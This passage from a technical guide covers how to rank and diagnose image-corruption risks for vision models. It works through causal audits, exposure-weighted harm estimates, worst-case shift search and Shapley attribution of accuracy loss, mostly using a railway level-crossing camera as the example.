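The evaluator first draws a causal graph. Each factor that affects image quality is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it changes. At the crossing, arrows run from light to exposure time and to gain, because the camera adjusts both when it is dark. Another arrow runs from exposure time to gain, because a longer exposure needs less amplification. All three factors have arrows to the image, which affects the model's output and whether that output is correct.

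Next, she defines the effect she wants to measure. The average causal effect, or ACE, of changing a factor V from v to v′ is

ACE(V: v → v′) = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

M measures performance. If M is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, its average, E, is the accuracy. do(V = v) means setting the factor V to v in every image, whatever its value would otherwise have been. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that lead into V, while the other factors vary as before. A negative ACE means that the change reduces accuracy, so an ACE of −7 is a drop of 7 points.

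Simply comparing long exposures with short ones would give a wrong answer, because the camera uses long exposures mostly in the dark. Suppose half the images are dark and the invented figures below apply.

| Light | Share of images with long exposure | Accuracy, short exposure | Accuracy, long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Daylight | 20% | 94% | 90% |

Over all the images, accuracy is 89.2 per cent for short exposures and 67.6 per cent for long ones, a difference of 21.6 points. But the difference is 8 points among dark images and 4 among daylight images, so a long exposure lowers accuracy by an average of only 6 points, and the other 15.6 points come from the darkness.

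The third step is therefore to choose the adjustment variables, the factors that the comparison must hold constant. The backdoor criterion is a standard rule for choosing them from the graph. Under this rule, light is an adjustment variable because it affects both exposure time and accuracy. Gain should not be held constant, because it depends on exposure time and adjusting for it would remove part of exposure time's effect on accuracy.

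Finally, the evaluator trains a separate statistical model, μ̂, to predict from the factor v and the adjustment variables w whether the vision model will be correct. For each of n images, she asks for two predictions, one with the factor at v′ and one with it at v, and averages the differences:

estimated ACE = (1/n) Σᵢ [μ̂(wᵢ, v′) − μ̂(wᵢ, v)]

Drenkow and colleagues use a random forest for μ̂. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can capture interactions. The vision model has to process each image only once.

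The ACE includes the knock-on effects of a change. A longer exposure adds blur but also allows a lower gain, so its ACE is the damage from the extra blur minus the benefit of less noise. A railway engineer needs to know this net effect when setting the camera's exposure. A developer who wants to know how badly the model handles blur alone has to hold the gain constant.

### The audit in ten simulated domains

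To check the method, Drenkow and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true effects. They generated ten random graphs, each linking five of ten corruptions, with a 50 per cent chance of an arrow between any two. For each graph, they drew a severity of 0, 1 or 2 for every corruption and applied the resulting mixtures to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, calling each result a domain. They tested three image classifiers, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, none of which had been trained on corrupted images.

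They found the true effect of each corruption by setting its severity to 0 and then to 1 in every image, redrawing the other severities from the graph, and measuring the change in accuracy. They also measured the drop in accuracy when each corruption was applied alone, as in an ordinary sweep. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 in the first domain, alongside the audit's estimates. The estimates are from the 2024 version of *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, which gives full results for all ten domains.

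| Corruption | Accuracy drop alone (points) | True drop in the combined domain | Audit's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Shot noise | 19.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Pixelation | 12.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Saturation | 11.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Impulse noise alone causes a drop almost three times as large as Gaussian blur alone, but in the combined domain each causes a drop of 7.0 points. Shot noise and pixelation swap ranks. Saturation, a change in colour strength, causes about the same drop in both cases but rises from fourth place to first.

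One likely reason for the smaller drops is that the images are already badly degraded. ResNet-50 classified 76.1 per cent of the clean images correctly but only 39.8 per cent of those in this domain, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. This cannot be the whole explanation, because lower contrast reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 14.1 points on its own but by 27.2 points in the second domain, where average accuracy was even lower. If the noise came after the loss of contrast, the same amount of noise would have covered more of the faint detail. Or the lower contrast may have led to higher severities of other corruptions, since the ACE includes such indirect effects. The published figures do not distinguish between these two explanations for the larger drop.

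In the full results for ResNet-50, ranking corruptions by the drop each causes alone identified the dominant shift in two of the ten domains, while the audit's estimates identified it in nine. The single-corruption ranking put impulse noise first in all eight domains that include it, but impulse noise was dominant in only two of them. In the one domain the audit got wrong, the corruption it ranked first was 0.6 points behind the dominant one. Across all three classifiers, the audit was right in 26 of 30 cases, and its wrong choices were all within 1.2 points of the dominant corruption.

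On average, the estimates were off by 0.76 points for ResNet-50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNeXt-B. These errors are small enough to identify a clear leader but too large to separate close candidates. The random graphs do not represent any real camera, so a sweep may be right more or less often than twice in ten at an actual site.

### What can go wrong

An evaluator may draw the wrong graph. Drenkow and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding or deleting up to four arrows at random and repeating the audit. Deleting arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, while adding them increased it by no more than 0.04. This is plausibly because a missing arrow can make the audit omit a factor it needs to adjust for, while an extra arrow usually adds a harmless one. An evaluator who is unsure whether light affects a camera setting should probably include the arrow.

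This test changed only the arrows between known factors. Hiding a factor completely could be much worse. Suppose rain at the crossing both darkens the scene and leaves drops on the camera window, but nobody records when it rains. The audit would attribute errors caused by the drops to the darkness, and collecting more images would not correct the mistake. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors can make an effect impossible to identify. They argue that engineers usually understand the camera well enough to list the important factors. This argument is more convincing for exposure and gain than for dirt and weather.

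The audit also needs a record of each factor for every image. Public image collections usually lack this information because their publishers have removed it to protect privacy or save space. Drenkow and colleagues therefore used simulated domains, and their method has yet to pass a comparable test on real footage. The railway owns the camera, so it can log the exposure time, gain and focus of every frame, but it would still have to label enough of the footage to know when the model was wrong.

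If an automatic camera always chooses the same exposure at a given light level, no two images will have the same light but different exposures, and it is impossible to separate their effects. The simulated domains avoid this problem because their severities were partly random. The railway could do the same by varying the exposure slightly at random for a few weeks, on a second camera that does not control the warnings.

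Another experiment tested models that divide a scene into separate objects, using computer-rendered scenes in which light, exposure and aperture were linked much as they are in photography. Two of the models, GNM and SPAIR, had almost the same average score (57.8 and 57.5), but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR. These results seem less settled than those for the ten domains, because the two versions of the paper differ on a third model, SPACE. The 2024 version describes SPACE as less sensitive than SPAIR, while the published version reports a lighting effect of 12.4 points for SPACE, four times SPAIR's.

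## Weighting the ranking by how often each condition occurs

Thick fog that halves a model's accuracy but comes once in ten years may cause fewer errors than a light haze on every autumn morning. To turn a sensitivity ranking into a risk ranking, the evaluator estimates the expected harm from each condition c, adding up its severities s:

expected harm(c) = Σₛ exposure(c, s) × added error(c, s) × cost(c, s)

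Exposure now refers to a single severity, the added error is the accuracy drop at that severity, and the cost is the harm one such error does. If misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, she calculates the sum for each and adds the two.

### Adding up the severities

The severity levels in a test grid rarely occur equally often in use. The first calculation for the level crossing ignored this. It used the mean drops and gave 140 extra errors per 10,000 images for fog and 44 for motion blur. The table below keeps the same total exposures and mean drops but gives each level its own exposure. Most of the fog is thin. The mast barely moves except in a gale, so most of the blurred images are badly blurred. All the figures are invented.

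| Level | Exposure to fog | Drop in fog (points) | Extra errors from fog | Exposure to blur | Drop under blur (points) | Extra errors from blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 12 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5% | 3 | 15 | 0.2% | 12 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2% | 6 | 12 | 0.3% | 22 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10 | 8 | 0.6% | 32 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3 | 0.8% | 40 | 32.0 |
| All | 20% | 7 (mean) | 50 | 2% | 22 (mean) | 61 |

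Motion blur now causes more errors than fog, although neither condition's total exposure nor its mean drop has changed.

Real damage can rise just as steeply with severity. *E-VLA* (2026), a study of robots that work in dark and blurred scenes, tested increasingly long camera exposures while adjusting the light. With ordinary images alone, the robot succeeded at a pick-and-place task in every attempt at 100 milliseconds, 85 per cent at 200, 40 per cent at 300 and none at 1,000. The average over the six exposure times was 45 per cent, which would badly underrate a robot whose exposures never exceed 200 milliseconds.

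The harm from a miss can also vary with the condition. In a gale on a clear day, the train driver may see the van and brake without the warning, but in thick fog he probably can't. If a miss in fog does 1.3 times as much harm as a miss under motion blur, fog ranks first again. The railway should also measure exposure as a share of train approaches, not of hours, because fog does no harm when no trains are running.

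The formula counts an image with both fog and blur under both conditions. If wind and rain usually occur together, it is better to enter "wind with rain" as its own condition and take its added error from a combined test.

### A break-even exposure

An evaluator can sometimes tell which condition ranks first from a rough idea of the exposures. In the hazard detection study by Richards, motion blur changed 20.1 per cent of verdicts from "hazardous" to "not hazardous", and low light changed 12.0 per cent. Suppose that all of these flips are missed hazards and that all misses are equally costly. Motion blur then causes more misses than low light only if

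exposure to motion blur × 20.1 > exposure to low light × 12.0

so its exposure must be more than about 60 per cent of low light's. If a car spends 30 per cent of its driving time in low light, motion blur would have to affect 18 per cent of its images to rank first. If it affects only 5 per cent, low light causes 360 misses per 10,000 images and motion blur about 100.

The break-even figure depends on the severities Richards chose. He simulated low light by multiplying the brightness of each image by factors from 0.8 down to 0.2, and a factor of 0.8 is only a slight dimming. If a car that drives mostly at night encounters the darker end of this range and misses 18 per cent instead of 12, motion blur would need about 90 per cent of low light's exposure to rank first. Low light and motion blur also tend to occur together.

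A condition present in every image can distort this calculation. If the car's camera compresses every image, exposure to JPEG compression is 100 per cent. Richards found that compression changed 10.2 per cent of verdicts to "not hazardous", so compression would outrank motion blur unless blur affected more than half of all images. But the clean images should already have the camera's usual compression, so only extra compression, such as when the data link is congested, counts as a separate condition.

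### Where exposure figures come from

Weather records are the best source for how often fog, snow and storms occur because they cover decades. The evaluator can use the formula given earlier to convert visibility recorded at the nearest weather station into a loss of contrast. But the station may be on a hill 20 kilometres away, while the crossing lies in a valley where fog collects. A few months of footage from the crossing would show how much visibility differs between the two sites.

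The metadata a camera saves with each image includes how long the shutter was open and how much the sensor amplified the signal. These settings help the evaluator estimate blur and noise, but not fog or mud.

Fleet logs, the records that deployed systems send back to the company, show when and where each system was running and often include some of its images. Software can measure the condition in those images. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, measured noise in KITTI, a collection of real driving footage, and selected the noisiest 10 per cent of frames. This works well for finding noisy images, but it can't measure exposure, because it selects a tenth of the frames however noisy the footage is. For that, the evaluator needs a fixed threshold, such as the noise level at which the model's accuracy starts to fall.

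Logs can also be a biased sample. Some systems upload images only after hard braking or a drop in the model's confidence score, and bad weather is probably more common at these moments than in ordinary operation. The evaluator should ask for a random sample of frames or at least find out what triggered each upload.

Software that recognises a condition makes mistakes, which matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of foggy frames but also 5 per cent of clear ones. If fog is present 1 per cent of the time, the program flags 5.85 per cent of all frames, nearly six times the true exposure. The evaluator can correct for this:

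exposure = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction recovers the true exposure of 1 per cent, but it is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the evaluator put that rate at 5.5 per cent instead of 5, she would get an exposure of only 0.4 per cent.

She also has to match the severities in the field to those in the test, which many benchmarks make difficult. *AegisBench* (2026) tests models that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Its severity levels are based on stated physical quantities, not field measurements, and its rain levels are settings of the program that draws the streaks, so nobody can look up how often each level occurs. Hasan and Peng did better in their crowd-counting study by comparing their simulated rain and snow with labelled photographs of real weather. They used two appearance statistics for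 each type of weather, and every simulated severity had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on both.

### Why rare conditions leave wide intervals

A year of footage from the crossing may contain 100,000 blurred frames but only four gales. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of gales, not the number of frames. If gales occur at random, four in one year gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 a year for the long-run average. Even if all gales last equally long, the interval for the estimated exposure of 2 per cent is then 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the 61 extra errors from motion blur could be anywhere from 17 to 155. The figure for fog is 50, which falls within that range, so the year of footage does not show whether motion blur or fog causes more errors.

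A condition that never appears in the footage can still have a substantial exposure. If the railway records for 90 days without seeing snow and treats the days as independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of days with snow is about 3/90, or one day in 30. Only recording for more days lowers this limit, and 90 days in summer provide no evidence about January.

### Searching for the worst plausible mix

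When it is this uncertain how often each condition occurs, the evaluator can look for the plausible mix of conditions that would do the most harm. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a method for finding it using only data from the original mix.

She begins by choosing which frequencies may change. If p is the probability of fog, the method adds a number δ to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive δ makes fog more common, and a δ of 0 leaves its frequency unchanged. She can use one δ for every condition, or separate ones for fog in winter and fog in summer. A parametric robustness set contains all the mixes of conditions she can get by varying the δs within a limit, such as a maximum length λ for the vector of δs. Everything else stays fixed, including what a foggy image looks like.

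Next she estimates the error rate for each mix. One way is to give foggy images more weight in the average, but if there are few of them, a handful of images may determine the whole result. Thams and colleagues instead use a second-order approximation:

error rate at δ ≈ error rate now + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g measures how fast the error rate changes as each δ moves away from 0, and the matrix H measures how those rates change. The evaluator can calculate both from the images she already has. For a single condition that is either present or absent and depends on nothing else, g is the covariance between the condition and the model's errors.

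Suppose fog is present in 20 per cent of the railway's images and raises the error rate from 6 to 13 per cent. Then g is 0.07 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0112, and H is 0.0112 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.0067. A δ of 1 doubles the share of foggy images to 40 per cent. The approximation gives an error rate of 8.9 per cent, close to the true 8.8. A δ of 3 raises the share to 83 per cent, and the approximation gives 13.8 per cent instead of the true 11.8. The error rate would be only 13 per cent even if every image were foggy, so the approximation is safe only for modest changes.

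The last step is to search for the δs within the limit that maximise the approximate error rate. This is a standard optimisation problem that existing software solves quickly.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a model that classified the gender of computer-generated faces. They used 31 parameters to vary the frequencies of attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst mix the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent, on average over 100 simulations. Searching with reweighted images took about 200 times as long and found a less harmful mix in 96 of the 100 simulations. The calculation would be the same for corruptions such as fog and blur if someone had recorded which images contained them.

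The worst mix also depends on which shifts the evaluator considers plausible. Using a single limit λ assumes that a one-unit change in log-odds is equally plausible for every condition. That change takes fog from 20 to 40 per cent but motion blur only from 2 to 5. With mean drops of 7 and 22 points, the extra fog adds 1.4 points to the error rate and the extra blur 0.7, so the search favours fog. But if fog at this crossing never exceeds 25 per cent, while a stormy winter could raise motion blur to 10, the extra fog would add at most 0.4 points and the extra blur 1.8. The method allows different limits for different conditions, and the railway should use weather records to set them.

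Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case result may be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. Their method can only change how common the recorded situations are. Whatever the value of δ, it can't add snow if no image in the data shows any, or make the fog thicker than it was in the footage.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

Conditions that nobody has thought of are a central concern of ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a camera that works as designed. The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition does this by exposing a functional insufficiency, which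 is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. If the crossing were a car, fog would be the triggering condition, and the model's poor detection of faint objects would be the functional insufficiency.

Developers who follow the standard divide scenarios into four groups by whether each scenario is known and whether it is hazardous. They test the system under known triggering conditions, then improve it or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving long distances in varied surroundings, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

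A risk ranking shows which known condition contributes the most harm. Lower-ranked conditions may still be unacceptable, since a system can have several intolerable weaknesses at once. The ranking also doesn't cover unknown scenarios, however carefully the evaluator estimates exposure.

### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

Exposure measures how often real fog occurs, but the added error in the formula usually comes from simulated fog. Multiplying the two gives a sound estimate only if simulated and real fog increase error by about the same amount. Researchers have mostly studied whether the models that do well on simulated corruptions also do well on real images. A risk ranking depends instead on whether the conditions that increase error the most in simulation also do so in reality.

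An early and influential result was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models in 213 settings. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the study measured effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

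Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on standard images, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted images, and β is the accuracy on shifted images of a typical model with the same acc₁. Effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs for the same task as ImageNet.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) responded with a test on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of model change that had helped on ImageNet-C, such as larger networks and more varied training images, also helped on these photographs. This result is compatible with the finding of Taori and colleagues, because the natural shifts they used were new photo collections, neighbouring video frames, and images selected because one network had misclassified them. None of these isolates fog, darkness or blur. The Flickr photographs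 test only one real corruption, so they can't show whether blur is worse than other conditions.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated and real weather directly. Their models label every pixel of a street scene and had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images. The team tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.76. The results for single conditions varied widely:

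| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A model's score in simulated fog was therefore a poor guide to its score in real fog, and its score in simulated frost was a better guide. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes images lighter, not darker.

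Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy on the whole but not for every type. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and treats the correlations as a reason to use simulated corruptions instead of capturing real ones. The overall correlation gives some support to this view for choosing the more robust of two models, but very little for ranking conditions by risk. If real snow did three times as much damage as simulated snow to every model, the correlations across models would be just as high, but the ranking of conditions could be completely different.

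A developer who tests only on ImageNet-C may report a gain that does not carry over to real cameras. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with different shutter speeds, apertures and sensor sensitivities, with the room lights on or off. Training ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort the training images to add variety, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0 to 57.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on the photographs from 49.6 to 49.1 per cent.

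The most harmful camera setting can also change with the scene. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with subjects that do not emit light, under six kinds of lighting. In one comparison under the same lighting, fast shutter speeds gave good images of the glowing screen but poor ones of the subject that emitted no light. A fast shutter speed might therefore be harmless when a model reads traffic lights but the worst condition when it looks for pedestrians. Even with the camera on automatic, ResNet-50 classified only 17.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 86.0 per cent of the original digital pictures, although some of that loss may come from rephotographing the pictures at all.

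None of these studies compares how several conditions rank in simulation with how they rank in reality at matched severity. One reason is that real-camera studies often have no shared severity scale, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out, so it is hard to match a photograph to a simulated level. Hasan and Peng acknowledge that their check on the appearance of rain and snow does not show whether robustness rankings hold in real weather. Paired clean images are also scarce. *AegisBench* relies on simulation partly because disaster images almost never come with a clear view of the same scene.

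Simulations can also combine several effects. The low-light corruption in *AegisBench* reduces the light, adds sensor noise and shifts the colours towards blue, and at its most severe the models detected nobody. The study doesn't show which of the three effects is responsible. If it is the blue shift, models using a camera that corrects its colours might do much better on a real night than the test suggests.

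The railway can make the missing comparison for the conditions at the top of its ranking. Its engineers could park the same van on the crossing on clear, foggy and windy days, in similar light and with the line closed, and measure the real drops. They would then add fog and blur of the same measured strength to the clear images and compare the simulated drops with the real ones. In the example, motion blur causes 61 errors and fog causes 50. If real fog causes a quarter more errors than simulated fog, and the simulated blur is accurate, fog ranks first.

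## Finding which shift caused a failure in the field

A risk ranking predicts which condition will cause the most harm. Once a system is in use, the evaluator may instead have to work backward from a drop in accuracy to find which of several changes since the model passed its tests is responsible.

An investigator can detect whether the images have changed, identify the kind of change, and then work out how much of the lost accuracy each change caused. Software can do the first two steps without knowing the correct answer for any new image, so it can monitor a system continuously. The third step requires labelled images, because without labels nobody knows how much accuracy the model has lost.

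### Detecting a change

A two-sample test compares recent images with reference images from when the evaluator validated the model. It gives the probability that two samples from one unchanged distribution would differ at least as much as these do. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the samples on a single number, such as the crossing model's confidence that something is on the track. For every confidence value, the evaluator finds the share of each sample below it, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 independent images in each sample, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5 per cent level.

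An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so evaluators usually compare the images' embeddings. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let k be a similarity score that is 1 for two identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the recent sample − 2 × average k between the samples

If nothing has changed, two images from the same sample are no more alike than two from different samples, and the result is close to 0. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the images between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples give a value as large as the original samples did.

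She can also train a second model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish recent images from reference images. If it is right only half the time on images it was not trained on, it has found no difference. The images it classifies most confidently can show her what has changed. But she has to train a new classifier for every batch of recent images.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the best test depends on the type of shift. Using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, they created shifts by drawing test sets with different shares of sick patients, women or images from a particular scanner. They then compared Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the diagnostic model's outputs with MMD tests on embeddings.

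The output tests were better at detecting changes in disease frequency than the embedding tests, which found fewer than half of them on average. But the output tests detected a change in the share of women among the chest X-ray patients less than 5 per cent of the time, which is about their false alarm rate. With 250 mammogram examinations, the output tests detected a change of scanner in only 25 per cent of trials, while the embedding tests detected it in at least 80 per cent unless the network had random weights. With 1,000 images, the two kinds of test together detected nearly every type of shift more than 80 per cent of the time.

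Detection also depends on which network produces the embeddings. The diagnostic model's own embeddings did not reveal a fall in the share of women from 44 to 25 per cent, even in large samples. Embeddings from networks trained on images without labels revealed changes in the share of women 85 per cent of the time with 250 images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic model keeps mainly the features relevant to its task, so other changes in the images have little effect on its embeddings.

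### Why the clearest change may be harmless

Suppose a software update moves the time stamp on the crossing camera's images from one corner to another, with no effect on the model's accuracy. A domain classifier can now tell old images from new ones every time. In the same month, mud covers part of the window in 4 per cent of the new images and none of the old ones. Without the time stamp, a classifier that recognises mud perfectly would be right only 52 per cent of the time on an equal mix of old and new images, because the other 96 per cent of the new images look like the old ones. If the mud lowers accuracy by 50 points on the images where it appears, it lowers accuracy across all the new images by 2 points. An evaluator who investigates the strongest signal will study the time stamp and miss the mud that caused this drop.

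Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, make the same point with a simple mathematical example. A model predicts a number Y from a number X by multiplying X by φ, while the true relationship is Y = θX plus random noise. The average of X then moves from μ₁ to μ₂. A common measure of how far a distribution has moved, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is (μ₂ − μ₁)²/2σ² in this case, where σ is the standard deviation of X. The formula contains neither φ nor θ. The rise in the model's average squared error is

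(μ₂² − μ₁²) × (θ − φ)²

If the model has learned the right slope (φ = θ), this is zero however far X has moved. If the slope is badly wrong, even a small movement in X can cause a large error.

Large samples make the problem worse, because a test on 100,000 independent images per sample can detect a gap as small as 0.6 percentage points in the outputs. A model can also become less accurate while the distribution of its outputs stays the same. For example, if blur makes the crossing model miss ten vans and report ten that are not there, the number of alarms does not change. When a test detects a change, the evaluator should therefore label a few hundred recent images and check whether accuracy has fallen before looking for the cause.

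### Image quality or disease frequency?

Roschewitz and colleagues also developed a procedure for telling a change in the images from a change in how common a disease is. Recalibrating the model's probabilities, which corrects for a new disease frequency, may make matters worse if the real change is a new scanner. The procedure starts once a test has detected a shift:

1. Estimate the new disease frequency from the model's outputs.
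2. Resample the reference images so that they have the same frequency.
3. Compare the embeddings again. If the difference is no longer significant, the cause was disease frequency alone.
4. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the model's outputs before and after resampling. If they differed significantly before but not afterwards, the disease frequency has changed as well.

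The share of trials in which the procedure named the right kind of shift depended on the number of new images:

| Actual change | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency | 500 | 85% |
| Disease frequency | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Disease frequency together with another change | 1,000 | 85% |

These are averages, and the results for combined changes varied considerably. When both the share of women and the disease frequency changed, the procedure was right 97 per cent of the time on one set of chest X-rays and 75 per cent on another.

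Step 2 assumes that sick patients' images look the same as before, and that healthy patients' do too. Corruption breaks this assumption and can make the procedure give the wrong result. If fog makes the crossing model report fewer obstructions, the estimated frequency of obstructions will fall even though the true frequency has not changed. Adjusting the reference images to the lower estimate may then make the outputs match, and the procedure would report a false change in frequency alongside the real change in the images. The mammogram tests provide little evidence about this risk, because a change of scanner rarely altered the outputs enough for the output tests to detect it.

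If one railway image in 10,000 shows an obstruction, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none, so the evaluator can't estimate how the frequency of obstructions has changed. She would need a much larger batch or a separate record of what was on the track.

Even a correct result does not fully identify the cause. If the images have changed, the cause could be a new scanner or a different mix of patients, and Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot distinguish between these. They suggest adding metadata, such as the scanner's model and the patients' ages. At the crossing, the equivalent would be a log of weather, exposure time and window cleaning.

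### Dividing the loss among several changes

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car maker's camera system judges whether there is a vehicle ahead and is right for 90 per cent of images. A year later, customers do more of their driving at night, many lenses are dirty, and accuracy has fallen to 68 per cent. The extra night driving alone would have reduced accuracy to 84 per cent, and the dirtier lenses alone would have reduced it to 82 per cent.

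The two changes would have cost 6 and 8 points separately, which explains only 14 of the 22 points lost. The other 8 points arise because a dirty lens does more damage at night. How much of the loss belongs to each change depends on which one the evaluator counts first:

| Order | Loss from night driving (points) | Loss from dirty lenses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Night driving first: 90 → 84 → 68 | 6 | 16 |
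| Dirty lenses first: 90 → 82 → 68 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 12 |

The averages are the Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. They always add up to the total loss, here 10 + 12 = 22. A change that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero, and one that improves accuracy gets a negative share.

Zhang and colleagues use this rule to explain why a model performs differently in two settings. Their method requires the model, a sample of labelled data from each setting, an error measure that applies to each example separately, and a causal graph of the variables. The evaluator uses the graph to write the joint distribution of the data as a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. These factors are the players in the game. For the car maker, two of them are the distribution of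 light levels and the distribution of dirt on the lens.

The value of a set S of factors is the loss that would result if only those factors had changed. In terms of accuracy,

v(S) = accuracy before − accuracy with only the factors in S changed

With n factors, the share of factor d is

share(d) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S with d added) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S that does not contain d, |S| is the number of factors in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. This gives the same result as averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. The number of sets doubles with each extra factor, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many factors.

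The shares depend partly on convention, because Shapley's rule splits the 8 points of interaction equally between night driving and dirt, and no measurement supports that split over any other. As in combined tests, interaction can't affect how two changes rank, but with three or more, ranking them by share can give a different order from ranking them by their separate losses.

### Estimating what never happened

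The model is 90 per cent accurate on the car maker's images from before the changes and 68 per cent accurate on those from afterwards. The car maker has no sample in which only the amount of night driving changed, so it must estimate the accuracy figures of 84 and 82 per cent. Zhang and colleagues make such estimates by reweighting the original data. If the share of night images has risen from 10 to 50 per cent, each original night image gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each daytime image a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The weighted accuracy estimates how the model would have performed with more night driving and no other change. To estimate the effect of several changes together, the evaluator multiplies each image's weights for those changes.

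Many variables don't fall into simple categories like day and night. For these, Zhang and colleagues train domain classifiers to estimate the odds that an example comes from the later sample. The weight for a variable is

weight = odds given the variable and its causes / odds given its causes alone

Used in this way, a domain classifier only sets the weights. The model's errors on the weighted examples determine the loss, so the classifier no longer determines which change matters most.

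Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three synthetic or partly synthetic datasets where they knew what had changed. It attributed the loss correctly, and simpler methods did not. They also applied it to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and made larger errors in the South. To create a known difference, they had removed many of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The method attributed 29.5 per cent of the rise in error to age. When they added older patients back to the training data, the performance gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6 per cent. This supports the conclusion that age mattered, but there is no independent figure to check the 29.5 per cent against.

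The method's application to medical images is less detailed. For models that detect tumours in tissue samples from five hospitals, it attributed most of the performance loss to a change in the images and little to a change in how images relate to labels. It treated each image as a single variable, so the result does not show whether staining, focus or scanner type was responsible. An evaluator who wants to separate these causes has to record each as its own variable.

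### When the attribution fails

The method assumes that the evaluator knows the causal graph and has observed every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues show that two different graphs can produce the same loss but require different explanations. If X causes Y and the distribution of X changes, the whole loss is attributed to X, but if Y causes X and the distribution of Y changes, it is attributed to Y. In general, the evaluator cannot tell from data alone which graph is right. The causal audit described earlier also relies on a graph, but it estimates the effect of a chosen change. This method divides a loss that has already occurred.

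The factors must also be able to change independently. Suppose the extra night driving takes place on salted winter roads, which make lenses dirty. If the graph has an arrow from night driving to dirt, some of the damage from dirt counts towards night driving, but if the evaluator leaves the arrow out, the increase in dirt looks like a separate cause. Recording road salt as its own variable would be better than either option.

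Finally, reweighting requires that everything in the later data occurred at least occasionally in the original data. Suppose 1 per cent of the original images came from dirty lenses and the share is now 50 per cent. Out of 2,000 original images, only 20 show the effect of dirt, and after reweighting they carry half the total weight. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 79 equally weighted images, so the figure of 82 per cent has a standard error of around 4 points. The car maker could not conclude from this that dirty lenses did more damage than night driving. If no lens had been dirty at first, there would be no such images to reweight, and the car maker's engineers would have to put dirt on a lens or simulate it.

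### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

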